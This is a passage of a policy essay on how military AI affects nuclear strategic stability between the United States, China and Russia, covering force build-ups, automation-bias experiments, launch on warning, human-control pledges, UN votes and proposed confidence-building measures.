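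Official documents are vaguer but carry more authority. In November 2025 China published a white paper on arms control that, for the first time, gave a chapter to outer space, cyberspace and AI. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang interprets the white paper as a sign of growing concern about "cross-domain entanglement", in which new technologies blur the boundaries between kinds of warfare. China also says in the white paper that it is improving its early warning, command and control, rapid response and missiles' ability to penetrate defences. Saalman still finds that most of what outsiders know about Chinese nuclear command comes from secondary sources.

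The studies are therefore fairly good evidence that Chinese specialists worry about American AI, but weak evidence that the worry has changed an official plan. What China has built is a better guide to whether its plans have changed.

### Has AI changed China's nuclear forces?

China is enlarging its nuclear forces faster than any other country. The Pentagon expects China's arsenal of about 620 warheads to pass 1,000 by 2030. Since March 2020 China has been building about 320 silos for solid-fuelled missiles in three fields in its northern deserts, and it is adding 30 elsewhere for older liquid-fuelled missiles. It is fitting its six missile submarines with a longer-range missile, the JL-3. It has also launched early-warning satellites and practised firing its missiles quickly.

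Kristensen and colleagues doubt that the silos were built for a single reason. Their list of likely reasons includes protecting the missiles from a first strike, overcoming missile defences, relying less on mobile launchers, keeping up with American, Russian and Indian improvements, and national prestige, but not AI.

The timing also counts against AI as the original cause. Xi began the expansion about ten years ago, according to UDN. Project Maven started in 2017, and the Tsinghua report came a year later. The timing of the silos is less clear evidence because work on them began in 2020, after both, but planning on that scale must have started well before construction.

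Two older fears, of missile defence and of conventional precision weapons, explain more. Missile defence has worried Chinese planners at least since the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. The Jamestown Foundation survey cites a Chinese military scholar who warned in 2018 that conventional precision weapons could threaten nuclear forces, and says that Chinese experts had long shared this fear. The location of the silos fits this second fear well, because all three fields lie beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles.

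| Change | Explanations that don't need AI | How fear of AI could have added to them |
|---|---|---|
| More warheads | Missile defences, growing rival arsenals, prestige | Planners may expect fewer warheads to survive |
| About 320 silos | Conventional missiles, a force that relied heavily on mobile launchers | A silo doesn't depend on staying hidden |
| Longer-range submarine missiles | The older missile could not reach the mainland United States from waters near China | Submarines can stay further from American sensors |
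| Early warning and fast launch | Silos are easy to target, and Russia and the United States do the same | Leaders may expect less time to decide |

The last column can't be dismissed. AI and precision weapons are hard to separate, since AI would find the weapons' targets. The silos would also be a sensible response to better tracking. Commercial satellites photographed them under construction, so China gave up hiding them and built many instead. Aiming two warheads at each of the 320 silos would take 640, more than a third of the roughly 1,800 that the United States has deployed.

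China can still hide which silos are full. The Pentagon said in 2025 that more than 100 of them probably held missiles, but Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several commercial satellite companies and found no widespread loading. If 100 are full and the United States doesn't know which, it would need 640 warheads to destroy those 100 missiles. If software could tell the full silos from the empty ones by studying years of traffic around them, 200 warheads would be enough. AI may threaten the silos in a different way from the mobile launchers, and China could remove that threat only by filling more silos.

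But China still seems to trust mobile launchers. It has built several new bases for them, and at the parade in September 2025 it displayed another mobile intercontinental missile, the DF-61. If fear of tracking software were driving the programme, China would probably spend much less on vehicles that survive by hiding.

Some Chinese actions that look like reactions to AI may have other causes. In April and May 2024, satellite images showed camouflage structures over more than 30 silos at Yumen, one of the three fields. Kristensen and colleagues think the covers probably protected repair work, because American intelligence had reported that corruption had left the Rocket Force with silo lids that didn't open properly. But a state might also build such covers to frustrate image-recognition software. It is also unclear whether the submarine test of July 2026 was a reaction to AI. The missile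 was apparently a JL-2, an older type that the Pentagon believes China has already replaced on its submarines.

China's possible shift to launch on warning matters most to the argument about one-sided integration. The Pentagon thinks China intends to make this shift, citing its solid-fuelled missiles, its satellites (probably five by early 2025) and its exercises in what the PLA calls "early warning counterstrike". In an exercise reported in 2021, a launch battalion learned that an enemy missile would destroy it in five minutes. The usual procedure was to evacuate, but the battalion's commander ordered the crews to fire from where they were. It is unclear whether their missiles were nuclear.

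Kristensen and colleagues are more cautious, since China could want the same equipment to disperse and fire quickly in a crisis, without planning to fire on a warning alone. They see little evidence that China has dropped its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. They also doubt that leaders who have purged the Rocket Force's commanders would trust the force with warheads in peacetime, and that distrust may guard against an accidental launch better than any agreement with Washington.

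Even if China adopts launch on warning, its use of AI could be a result of that policy rather than a cause. Telling a real attack from a false alarm within minutes takes a lot of data and labour, and the Jamestown Foundation survey argues that China's early-warning programme gives it more reason to use AI. On this account, China built the silos for older reasons, then needed early warning to protect them, and is now interested in AI to handle the warnings.

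AI could still affect how far the build-up goes, even if missile defence prompted it. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, the Times suggested that fear of American AI might make China less willing to limit its arsenal. Some Chinese analysts, writing in Shanghai in 2025, argued that American use of AI in nuclear command raised the requirements for China's "strong strategic deterrent system". But Xi had already called for such a system in 2022, so the analysts were giving a new reason for an existing policy.

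### Russian systems and ideas of deterrence

Russia's use of AI is most visible in Ukraine. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that carries a small computer with an American Nvidia processor and can search for targets by itself. The account comes from Russia's enemy, but it includes details of the drone's parts. Russia depends on imported electronics, such as this processor, for some of its military AI.

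Little is publicly known about AI in Russia's nuclear forces, except that the Poseidon torpedo has to steer itself. Russian officials often call their command systems automated, but that word can mean anything from a simple relay to a neural network.

Russian ideas about deterrence also differ from American ones, which could cause misunderstanding. American writers usually use "deterrence" to mean a threat that prevents an attack. Russian official documents use the term "strategic deterrence", which combines nuclear and conventional forces with diplomatic, economic and information measures. The Russian word, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "holding back". In Russian military writing, deterrence can continue after a war has begun, for example through a limited strike meant to persuade the enemy to stop.

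American software could easily misread such a signal. If Russia destroyed one remote radar station to show resolve, a program trained on air campaigns might classify the strike as the start of a larger attack. American officers who thought deterrence had already failed might accept that classification.

Russian planners have long expected a major war to open with a massed attack by aircraft and conventional missiles, aimed partly at Russia's nuclear forces and command posts. The nuclear deterrence policy that Vladimir Putin signed in 2020 lists missile defences, strike drones, and conventional precision and hypersonic weapons among the dangers that Russia may have to counter. It doesn't mention AI, but software that speeds up the planning of an air campaign would make most of those weapons more threatening.

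Tracking software may upset Russia's plans less than China's. Putin said in October 2018 that Russia would launch once its warning system had confirmed an attack, before the enemy's missiles landed. Moscow may therefore be more alarmed by American AI that helps hackers or drones disable its warning radars and satellites.

### American fears

The United States has similar worries about its rivals' AI. A 2024 report from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on American nuclear weapons, warned that AI, quantum computing and better sensors might expose American missile submarines. It suggested exploring a mobile intercontinental missile as a supplement, according to Saalman. Chinese researchers, however, feared that American AI would find China's mobile launchers, so each side seems most aware of the weaknesses of the forces it already has.

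Chinese writing partly supports the American fear. The Jamestown Foundation survey describes proposals to use large numbers of cheap underwater drones to watch the narrow waters that missile submarines pass through and follow any submarine they find. Other Chinese experts doubt that anyone could deploy enough drones, so an American planner who read only the proposals would be more alarmed than one who read both sides.

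The greatest concern in Washington is the combination of AI with launch on warning. At a Senate hearing in December 2025, Marshall Billingslea, a former American arms control envoy, said that China's posture created "kind of a hair trigger" and that AI could cause real problems if humans did not fully control it. Lokmat Times' *US Senate sounds alarm on China’s nuclear surge, AI war risks* (2025) reports that Billingslea also expected China to deploy as many strategic nuclear weapons as the United States by 2035, if not sooner. Kristensen and colleagues see no evidence that China's expansion will lead to parity. The Pentagon's highest projection was 1,500 warheads by 2035, less than half of the current American stockpile, and the Pentagon has left that projection out of its last three annual reports.

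American forecasts of China's nuclear arsenal have been much too high before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought that China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected over 460 for 2020, but the Pentagon's estimate in 2020 was in the low 200s. Wohlstetter found that American forecasts of Soviet forces had usually been too low, so Washington does not always overestimate its rivals. But the forecasts about China suggest that it could also greatly overestimate China's AI programme and react accordingly.

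Logistics may be the first area where Chinese AI makes an American estimate outdated. Wang and colleagues point out that AI could let the PLA move supplies faster and with fewer people, so earlier estimates of how quickly it can mobilise may need revising. American planners count on seeing ships, fuel and ammunition gather on the coast before any invasion of Taiwan. If China needed less time for this, the United States would have less warning and might feel it had to move its own forces at the first ambiguous sign. China would then see American bombers arriving in the region before it had decided whether to invade.

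The United States also tries to slow China's military AI by restricting sales of advanced chips. Stanciuc reports that Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security told the Times that the American lead in such chips adds to Chinese worry. The restrictions may well hold back Chinese military AI, but they also widen the gap that Chinese researchers fear and give Beijing a reason to rely on more missiles instead of better software.

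## Does the danger pass as both sides learn what the systems can do?

Many of the fears in Beijing and Washington concern new systems, so those fears might fade with experience. The participants in RAND's 2017 workshops agreed that the riskiest time comes immediately after AI makes something new possible, such as tracking launchers or advising leaders on escalation. Geist and Lohn call this the break-in period. If a new capability arrives in peacetime, its owners may have time to make it more reliable, or at least learn its limits, before they depend on it in a crisis. Eventually the system would make fewer mistakes than people do and would help keep the peace.

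Peter W. Singer, who writes about military technology, argues in AI Frontiers that arms races are most dangerous in their earliest stages, when leaders don't yet understand the new weapons. Before the First World War, many leaders believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, and this belief helped hurry them into war. Armies learned only by fighting that these technologies favoured the defender. The example supports Singer's claim about early danger, but it gives less support to the hope that rivals will have time to learn in peace.

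### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

Horowitz divides the life of a military technology into three periods, according to how well people think it works and how well it really does.

In a period of overconfidence, people expect more from the technology than it can deliver and stop checking its output. A state might trust a warning program trained on too little data, or take risks in a crisis because it overrates its own surveillance. Horowitz thinks AI is most likely to harm strategic stability during this period. In 2003, mistakes by the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three allied airmen. The crews had come to rely on the automatic settings.

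Disappointment can then lead to a period of distrust, which Horowitz calls a trust gap. The technology keeps improving, but its users expect too little of it. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles even though better breech-loading and repeating ones were available. In a nuclear warning system, distrustful officers might ignore a program that correctly identifies an alarm as false.

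In the last period, calibration, people's expectations match what the technology can do, so they are least likely to follow bad advice or reject good advice.

Horowitz presents this sequence as a conceptual model and notes that some technologies skip the early swings. DVD players, for example, improved steadily, and expectations rose with them. An accident can also turn an organisation against a technology it has already adopted. Perfectly calibrated trust may not be ideal for detecting missile attacks, since officers who slightly distrust a good program are more likely to catch its rare mistakes.

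### Does knowing more about AI reduce automation bias?

The main evidence that knowledge helps comes from an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked them to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. After answering, participants usually received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could then change their answers. People with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25 per cent for people with slightly more background and 16 per cent for those with the most.

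The pattern fits the idea that a little knowledge makes people overconfident, but it's weak evidence of how people change over time, because Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one moment and did not follow anyone as they learned. The percentages also include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so the drop to 16 per cent could reflect better judgement or more stubbornness.

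A later experiment tested people more like those who will use such systems. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age who had been to university. They estimate that in the easier rounds the cadets followed the AI's wrong advice about 8 per cent of the time, and the public group about 18 per cent.

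This is encouraging, but the cadets were also better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have little reason to reject advice. The difference in how the two groups responded to advice remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but they acknowledge that they can't prove training caused it.

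They also report that cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice, with both groups failing to follow it in about 45 per cent of rounds. That figure probably overstates distrust, because it seems to include rounds in which a cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. The percentages are based on 516 rounds, close to the total of about 524 easy rounds in which cadets would have received AI advice.

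Older research suggests that better systems can make automation bias worse. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more such errors with automation that was consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. This is a particular problem for nuclear warning, because an officer may see a program classify thousands of harmless events correctly but never see it tested on a real attack. Years of good results would strengthen the officer's trust without showing whether the program would classify a real attack correctly.

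### When two states are in different periods

Horowitz's model describes how people view a technology that their own side might use. Applying it to two rivals is an untested inference. The owner of a tracking system and the state it threatens may be in different periods of the model at the same time.

Suppose the rival's system would actually destroy 60 of the state's 100 mobile launchers on average. The state needs 20 surviving launchers, so its plan is sound. But either government might think the system would destroy 90, or only 30.

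| Owner expects to destroy | Threatened state expects to lose | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 30 | The owner makes bold demands and the other state feels safe enough to refuse |
| 90 | 90 | The owner is tempted to strike first and the other state to launch early |
| 30 | 90 | The other state raises its alert level and the owner doesn't understand why |
| 30 | 30 | Both stay calm until a test or leak shows that the system is better than they thought |
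| 60 | 60 | Both expect 40 launchers to survive, and the other state keeps its plan |

If the owner trusts a system that its rival discounts, the rival may see no reason to hide its launchers better or offer concessions. The rival correctly expects its forces to survive an attack but misjudges how the owner will behave. An owner that attacked expecting ten warheads in reply would be hit by about 40.

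If the rival instead fears a system that its owner knows to be weak, the owner will have trouble reassuring the rival. If the owner admitted that the software works badly, the rival would suspect a trick. The owner may also not want to admit it, because the rival's fear is useful in bargaining. The owner might then see the rival putting missiles on alert and, knowing that its own software threatens nobody, conclude that the rival is planning an attack.

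The owner can usually learn faster because it can test its software on its own vehicles and study the failures, while the rival has to judge from outside. Wars give the rival some evidence. Singer reports that American forces, which used AI to help track and assign targets, struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Maven system gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. A Chinese planner could learn from this how fast American targeting has become, but would learn much less about whether it would find launchers hidden in Chinese mountains.

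Even if both sides judge a system correctly, this will not reassure a state whose forces the system can destroy. If the system really would destroy 90 launchers, the threatened state would learn from experience that its plan no longer works, and it would have a good reason to launch on warning.

### The case that stability will hold

Horowitz argues that many warnings about AI and nuclear war assume that states will behave foolishly. Militaries want systems that work, and serious safety flaws keep a system from working. The American armed forces test new equipment strictly, and they have adopted AI more slowly because it is hard to validate. People also make fatal mistakes when they are tired, angry or badly trained, so software that replaces some of their work could reduce errors. Geist and Lohn likewise think that a proven AI adviser could make miscalculation less likely.

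AI could help most in early warning. A program that recognises a launch sooner gives leaders more time to think before the missiles arrive. More reliable warning would also make it less dangerous for a state to stay ready to retaliate quickly. In the earlier example of launch on warning, the chance of a mistaken launch was 0.2 per cent a year. If AI rejected nine in ten false alarms and nothing else changed, the risk would fall to 0.02 per cent. But leaders would have good reason to take the remaining alarms more seriously. If their chance of acting on a false alarm rose from one in 50 to one in five, the risk would return to 0.2 per cent.

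Geist and Lohn also warn that if a government trusts its software to predict when a rival will escalate, it may risk provocations that uncertainty would have discouraged.

Horowitz also thinks AI could strengthen some retaliatory forces. A country with few nuclear weapons might use uncrewed submarines or bombers that stay out for months, which would be harder to destroy than crewed ones that return to base more often. Most governments would hesitate to give up that much control, though Russia's Poseidon is an exception. A faster conventional war would not necessarily lead to a nuclear one either, since nuclear powers already plan for the possibility of losing badly and quickly. Horowitz adds that this is less reassuring where conventional and nuclear forces share command networks. Together with his doubts that AI will make launchers and submarines easy to destroy, these points make a serious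 case that the danger is exaggerated.

Horowitz's main prediction is that states confident in their second strike will be more careful with AI in their nuclear forces, as Perimeter illustrated. A confident state gains little from a machine that launches faster but might launch by mistake. This may be one reason senior American officials have sounded unenthusiastic about AI in the core of their nuclear systems. Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons fits its weaker conventional position, and North Korea or even Pakistan might find automation more tempting. Horowitz also expects dictators who distrust their soldiers to accept more risk, because software can leave fewer people able to disobey a launch order.

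Horowitz's prediction is plausible, and the cyber wargame in which vulnerable teams considered delegating or automating launch authority gives it some support. But it isn't very reassuring about one-sided integration. If American AI made China doubt its second strike, China would move from the group of states Horowitz expects to be careful towards the group he expects to take risks, even if the United States remained confident and cautious.

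The claim that militaries wait for systems that work also looks weaker after 2026. In a January memorandum for the US Department of War (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove obstacles, and created a board that can waive requirements not set by law. In June, Donald Trump signed a directive that also calls for faster adoption but requires fielded systems to be "robust, steerable, controllable", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). These policies apply to the whole department, and its nuclear forces may well adopt AI more carefully than its offices do. Still, Horowitz thinks the danger is greatest when enthusiasm leads people to field a system with unsolved safety problems,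 and Hegseth's instructions make that more likely.

### If humans keep the launch decision

Singer is confident that no government will let a machine decide on nuclear war. He argues that leaders dislike giving up control, and he expects voters to punish any who proposed it. American law for the 2025 fiscal year calls for a human in the loop, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to order a launch. Singer also cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI products, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

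Singer adds that armies need AI to find moving targets in fast conventional wars, whereas nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets chosen in advance. That is a good reason not to automate the launch decision. But mobile launchers are also moving targets, so software built to find them in a conventional war could alarm a nuclear rival even if humans made every nuclear decision.

Sethi's *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* lists four ways in which military AI could weaken deterrence, including exposing retaliatory forces and leading a state to overestimate its advantage. All four could arise even if a human makes the launch decision. Singer expects AI to make war more likely through arms racing, miscalculation and faster weapons.

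### Software that changes in weeks and forces that last decades

Both sides need time with a system to learn its strengths and faults. Hegseth's memorandum requires the department to be able to field the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and he wants it to push out updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". A military that changes its software this quickly will also prevent its rival from learning what the software can do.

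The owner may struggle to keep up too. As a rough rule, testers need about 3,000 trials without a serious error to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000. At 20 realistic trials a day, officers would need 150 days. If a new model replaced the old one after 60 days, they would have completed only 1,200 trials, enough to show that the rate was below about one in 400. Simulations can run much faster, but they can't fully reproduce how tired people use the software in a real crisis. The June directive requires a yearly review of key guidance, but after a year the officers in this example would be using their seventh model.

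Some lessons carry over from one model to the next. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told an adviser had undergone extensive testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human or AI. Officers with that habit would be careful with a new program until somebody had tested it. A rival's officers could learn the same habit, but they can't see the test results.

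Nuclear forces change much more slowly than AI models. Five years after China started on its new silo fields, most were probably still empty. A military that changed its AI models every two months would have used 30 of them in that time. A state has to choose its silos and submarines long before it can know which software they will face.

Forces built out of fear can also remain after the fear has passed. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By the autumn of 1961 American intelligence had learned from satellite photographs that this "missile gap" did not exist, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. It had other reasons to want them, so the false alarm explains only part of the build-up. Launch procedures can last just as long, even though a government could change them quickly. Russia still has the option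 of launching on warning, half a century after the Soviet Union developed it. If China adopted launch on warning because it overrated American software, it might keep the policy long after learning the truth.

### What experts expected by 2040

Geist and Lohn described four possible futures for AI up to 2040: a plateau, steady progress, a sudden but limited jump, and superintelligence. They focused on steady progress and the limited jump, in which AI would far outperform people at some difficult tasks but still make mistakes. They thought it reasonable to expect that by 2040 AI could play parts of military wargames better than any human, and that commanders would then treat its suggestions as at least equal to a human adviser's.

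Much of this has happened earlier than forecast. One of their benchmarks was the computer strategy game StarCraft, and in 2019 a program from the AI company DeepMind reached its highest league. American commanders used AI decision support throughout the 2026 war with Iran, although nobody has shown publicly that it advises them better than experienced officers do. Other experts' forecasts were further off. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which AI researchers expected, on average, that AI would take about 45 years to be able to do mathematical research. By late 2026, AI was proving conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

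Expectations about nuclear forces have held up better. The workshop participants assumed that future weapons would resemble those already in development, because military procurement is slow. In 2026 the United States still relies on Minuteman III missiles, first deployed in 1970. The participants' main disagreement, over whether AI can find a rival's hidden launchers, remains publicly unresolved.

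Early progress is partly good news because, as Horowitz points out, more capable systems may also be more reliable and so cause fewer accidents. But the danger can pass only if new capabilities arrive slowly enough for people to get used to them. If one arrived every ten years and took two years to understand, a nuclear power would spend a fifth of its time in a break-in period. If one arrived every six months and also took two years to understand, about four break-in periods would always overlap, and any crisis would involve systems that neither side fully understood.

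## How could rivals adjust to each other's military AI?

If new systems keep arriving before either side understands the last ones, rivals can't just wait for the danger to pass. They would have to change their forces, rules or communications to account for each other's software. Cold War governments often made such changes, but mostly in response to things satellites could photograph or inspectors could count.

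### Whether to show a capability or hide it

A state that finds a new way to track mobile launchers can reveal it or keep it secret. Revealing the method may make a rival more cautious in a dispute, but the rival will also look for a countermeasure. The method will work for longer if it stays secret, but the rival may overestimate it. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long argue that the choice depends largely on how easily the state could replace the capability and how easily the rival could counter it. A state has most reason to hide a capability that it can't replace and that its rival could quickly counter.

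Tracking software is often easy to counter once a rival knows how it works. A program that recognises launchers by a quirk in their radio signal, for example, may fail as soon as the rival changes its radios. Two hundred radar satellites, by contrast, are hard to counter and impossible to hide. By Green and Long's reasoning, a state that had both would talk freely about the satellites and say nothing about the program, so its rival would learn only what it could have seen for itself.

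Honest disclosure of what the system can do could calm the rival, but it could also help the rival evade the system. Suppose the hypothetical state with 100 mobile launchers fears losing 90, when the system would really destroy 60. If the owner could prove the true figure, the state would expect 40 survivors, twice as many as it needs. But a convincing proof would have to include test results showing which kinds of launcher escaped and why. If the state used those results to hide another 30 launchers, the system would destroy only 30, half as many as before.

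The owner would also struggle to prove its claims about its AI. It could demonstrate an old version of the program or set the current one to perform badly. New START's inspectors could match a missile to its identifier, but anyone can copy a program in seconds. Engineers can calculate a short code, called a cryptographic hash, that changes if anybody alters the program. Inspectors could use it to confirm that a computer holds the program they tested, but they couldn't use it to rule out that the military has another.

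*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), a study from the Institute for Security and Technology in California, argues that a full arms control treaty on AI faces considerable obstacles. Governments don't yet know what they would gain or lose from the technology, so they have little reason to negotiate. Experts also disagree about whether to limit the technology itself or particular uses of it. Some academics have suggested regulating computing power, data centres or skilled staff as stand-ins for AI capability.

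Limits on computing power would probably fail to restrict tracking software, because it needs so few chips. Covering China takes 9.6 million pictures of one square kilometre each, with a million pixels per picture at one-metre resolution. If one chip can search 500 of these pictures a second, 20 chips could search the whole country in 16 minutes, and no satellite could pick out the room that held them.

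Wehsener and colleagues recommend confidence-building measures, which are steps such as notification, dialogue or shared rules that lower the risk of misreading a rival. They sort these into four groups: giving up or limiting AI in certain weapons, agreeing on standards for safe use, training officials, and improving communication in a crisis. They also rate each measure by how much effort and collaboration it needs. The training measures reflect their tabletop exercise, in which players trusted human advisers more than software and policymakers knew too little about AI to judge a system.

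### Pledges to keep humans in control

The most popular measure is a promise that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States made this promise in a 2022 paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Horowitz counts China among the states that have said something similar. The promise addresses the real danger that a machine might launch missiles because of a faulty sensor or a broken communications link. Leaders also give up little by making it, since most want to keep the decision anyway.

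The promise does nothing about tracking, since a state would lose just as many launchers whether a person or a program ordered the attack. It also does little about speed, because a president could approve a program's first suggestion within 90 seconds and still keep the promise. In the earlier example of launch on warning, the whole risk of a mistaken launch came from human leaders who believed a false alarm.

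Rivals can't check such a promise, because a state could install automatic launch software and leave it switched off until a crisis. They may also disagree about what it means. One government might think an officer with ten seconds to veto a launch is in control, while another might require the officer to examine the raw sensor data and give a positive order. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes proposals published in September 2026 by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, who both take part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the United States and China don't use the same words for very different degrees of automation.

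The Arms Control Association proposes going further than the promise. Nuclear powers would keep their early-warning systems separate from the systems that authorise a launch, so that a person would have to carry information between them. When modernising old command networks, they would preserve the existing layers of human oversight and leave out unnecessary software. These steps would protect a state from its own errors even if its rival didn't believe it had taken them. They would also take time. A state that plans to ride out an attack before retaliating could easily spare five minutes for a person to question a warning, but a state that launches on warning might have only ten minutes in total.

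### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China and the United States held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024), those talks probably did not cover nuclear decisions. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House announced the agreement, and China's official summary of the meeting included it. The agreement had no definitions or means of verification, and no formal talks on AI followed for about a year and a half.

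In May 2026, after Donald Trump visited Beijing, China confirmed that it would hold a formal dialogue with the United States on governing AI (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). The two presidents also agreed to build a relationship of "strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' summaries and found that they meant different things by the phrase. Washington presented the summit as a set of deals, while Beijing presented it as the start of a doctrine.

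The United States and China agreed on more when Xi visited Washington in September. They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). InfoCom, a Greek technology site, pointed out that the White House had not specified which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would have to share. China's foreign ministry added that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on communicating in a crisis, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

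Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aims of the dialogue in November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Such exchanges might make both sides' software safer, but China would not learn from them how well American software can find Chinese launchers.

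Accounts of the Shenzhen summit on 19 November differ about AI. After returning to Washington, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Trump told reporters the same day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

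The official texts contain much less. The joint declaration by Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin, printed in full in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but doesn't mention AI. In China's summary of the Xi-Trump meeting, relayed by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* adds that, according to the Chinese side, both countries promised closer cooperation on AI. Neither account of the Chinese summary mentions a rule for military operations, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks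 contained one.

On the official record, the two governments agreed in Shenzhen to cooperate more on AI, and Xi endorsed human control of it in general terms. The military rule comes from an American official's spoken account of a private conversation. That account may well be accurate, since it fits what Xi said in public, but China has not committed to the rule in writing. The Biden–Xi statement is still the clearest commitment on nuclear weapons that both governments have published.

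Bessent also gave two versions of the rule, one covering "any military decisions" and the other covering "major military actions". Ship defences that automatically shoot down incoming missiles would break the first version but not the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

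### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly voted on military AI in 2024 and 2025, the latest years with available results. Its resolutions aren't binding, but the votes show which governments object to the idea of common rules. The UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* records the 2024 vote in the Assembly's disarmament committee, and the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records the two 2025 votes.

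| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | Nuclear-armed states against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, committee vote, 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 | North Korea, Russia |
| Military AI, Assembly vote, 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| AI in nuclear command, Assembly vote, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |

The United States began opposing the general resolution on military AI in 2025, after Trump returned to office. That year's text did little more than arrange informal discussions in Geneva.

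In the vote on nuclear command, France, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed a demand that resembles their own promise. One possible reason is that the resolution goes further than that promise by calling for human control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, not just the decision to launch. That could cover software that sorts sensor data or routes messages. The resolution also refers to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, which the three governments may not have wanted to endorse. China, India and Pakistan did not vote against it.

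India told the UN in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). It also called for de-alerting, or making missiles slower to launch, for example by storing their warheads elsewhere. De-alerting would reduce the danger of a mistaken launch far more than a promise about AI would. But crews need time to put the warheads back, and that time becomes more dangerous as rivals get better at tracking launchers. A state that feared for its launchers would probably make its missiles quicker to launch instead.

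The states most eager for rules on AI in nuclear weapons have no such weapons themselves. In December 2026, 75 countries at a conference on the treaty banning nuclear weapons urged nuclear powers to keep their arsenals entirely under human control. ETV Bharat, an Indian news outlet, reported that all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away.

### Rules for encounters and accidents

Sixty countries support the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. Their promises include testing their systems, training the people who use them and being able to switch off a system that misbehaves. These practices could reduce accidents and automation bias, but China and Russia have not joined, and nobody checks whether the countries that have joined keep their promises. The first version also called for human control of nuclear decisions,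 but the version that countries later endorsed did not. The declaration also leaves countries free to build excellent software for finding a rival's missiles, even if they follow every rule.

Horowitz suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Under the older agreement, American and Soviet captains promised not to simulate attacks on each other's ships and to signal their intentions when manoeuvring close by. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints. The agreement needed no inspectors, because each captain could see what the other ship was doing.

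Horowitz's version would give the two sides a forum for sharing information about machine-learning systems they deploy, and could build on the talks that China and the United States already hold about encounters at sea. It might, for example, require an uncrewed vessel to stay two kilometres from a crewed warship and to transmit a signal when it is steering itself. The other side could check compliance with both rules using its own radar and radios. An officer who saw the vessel turn oddly would know that a program had probably made the choice, and would have less reason to read it as a political message. Rules like these might have prevented some of the confusion in RAND's naval wargame.

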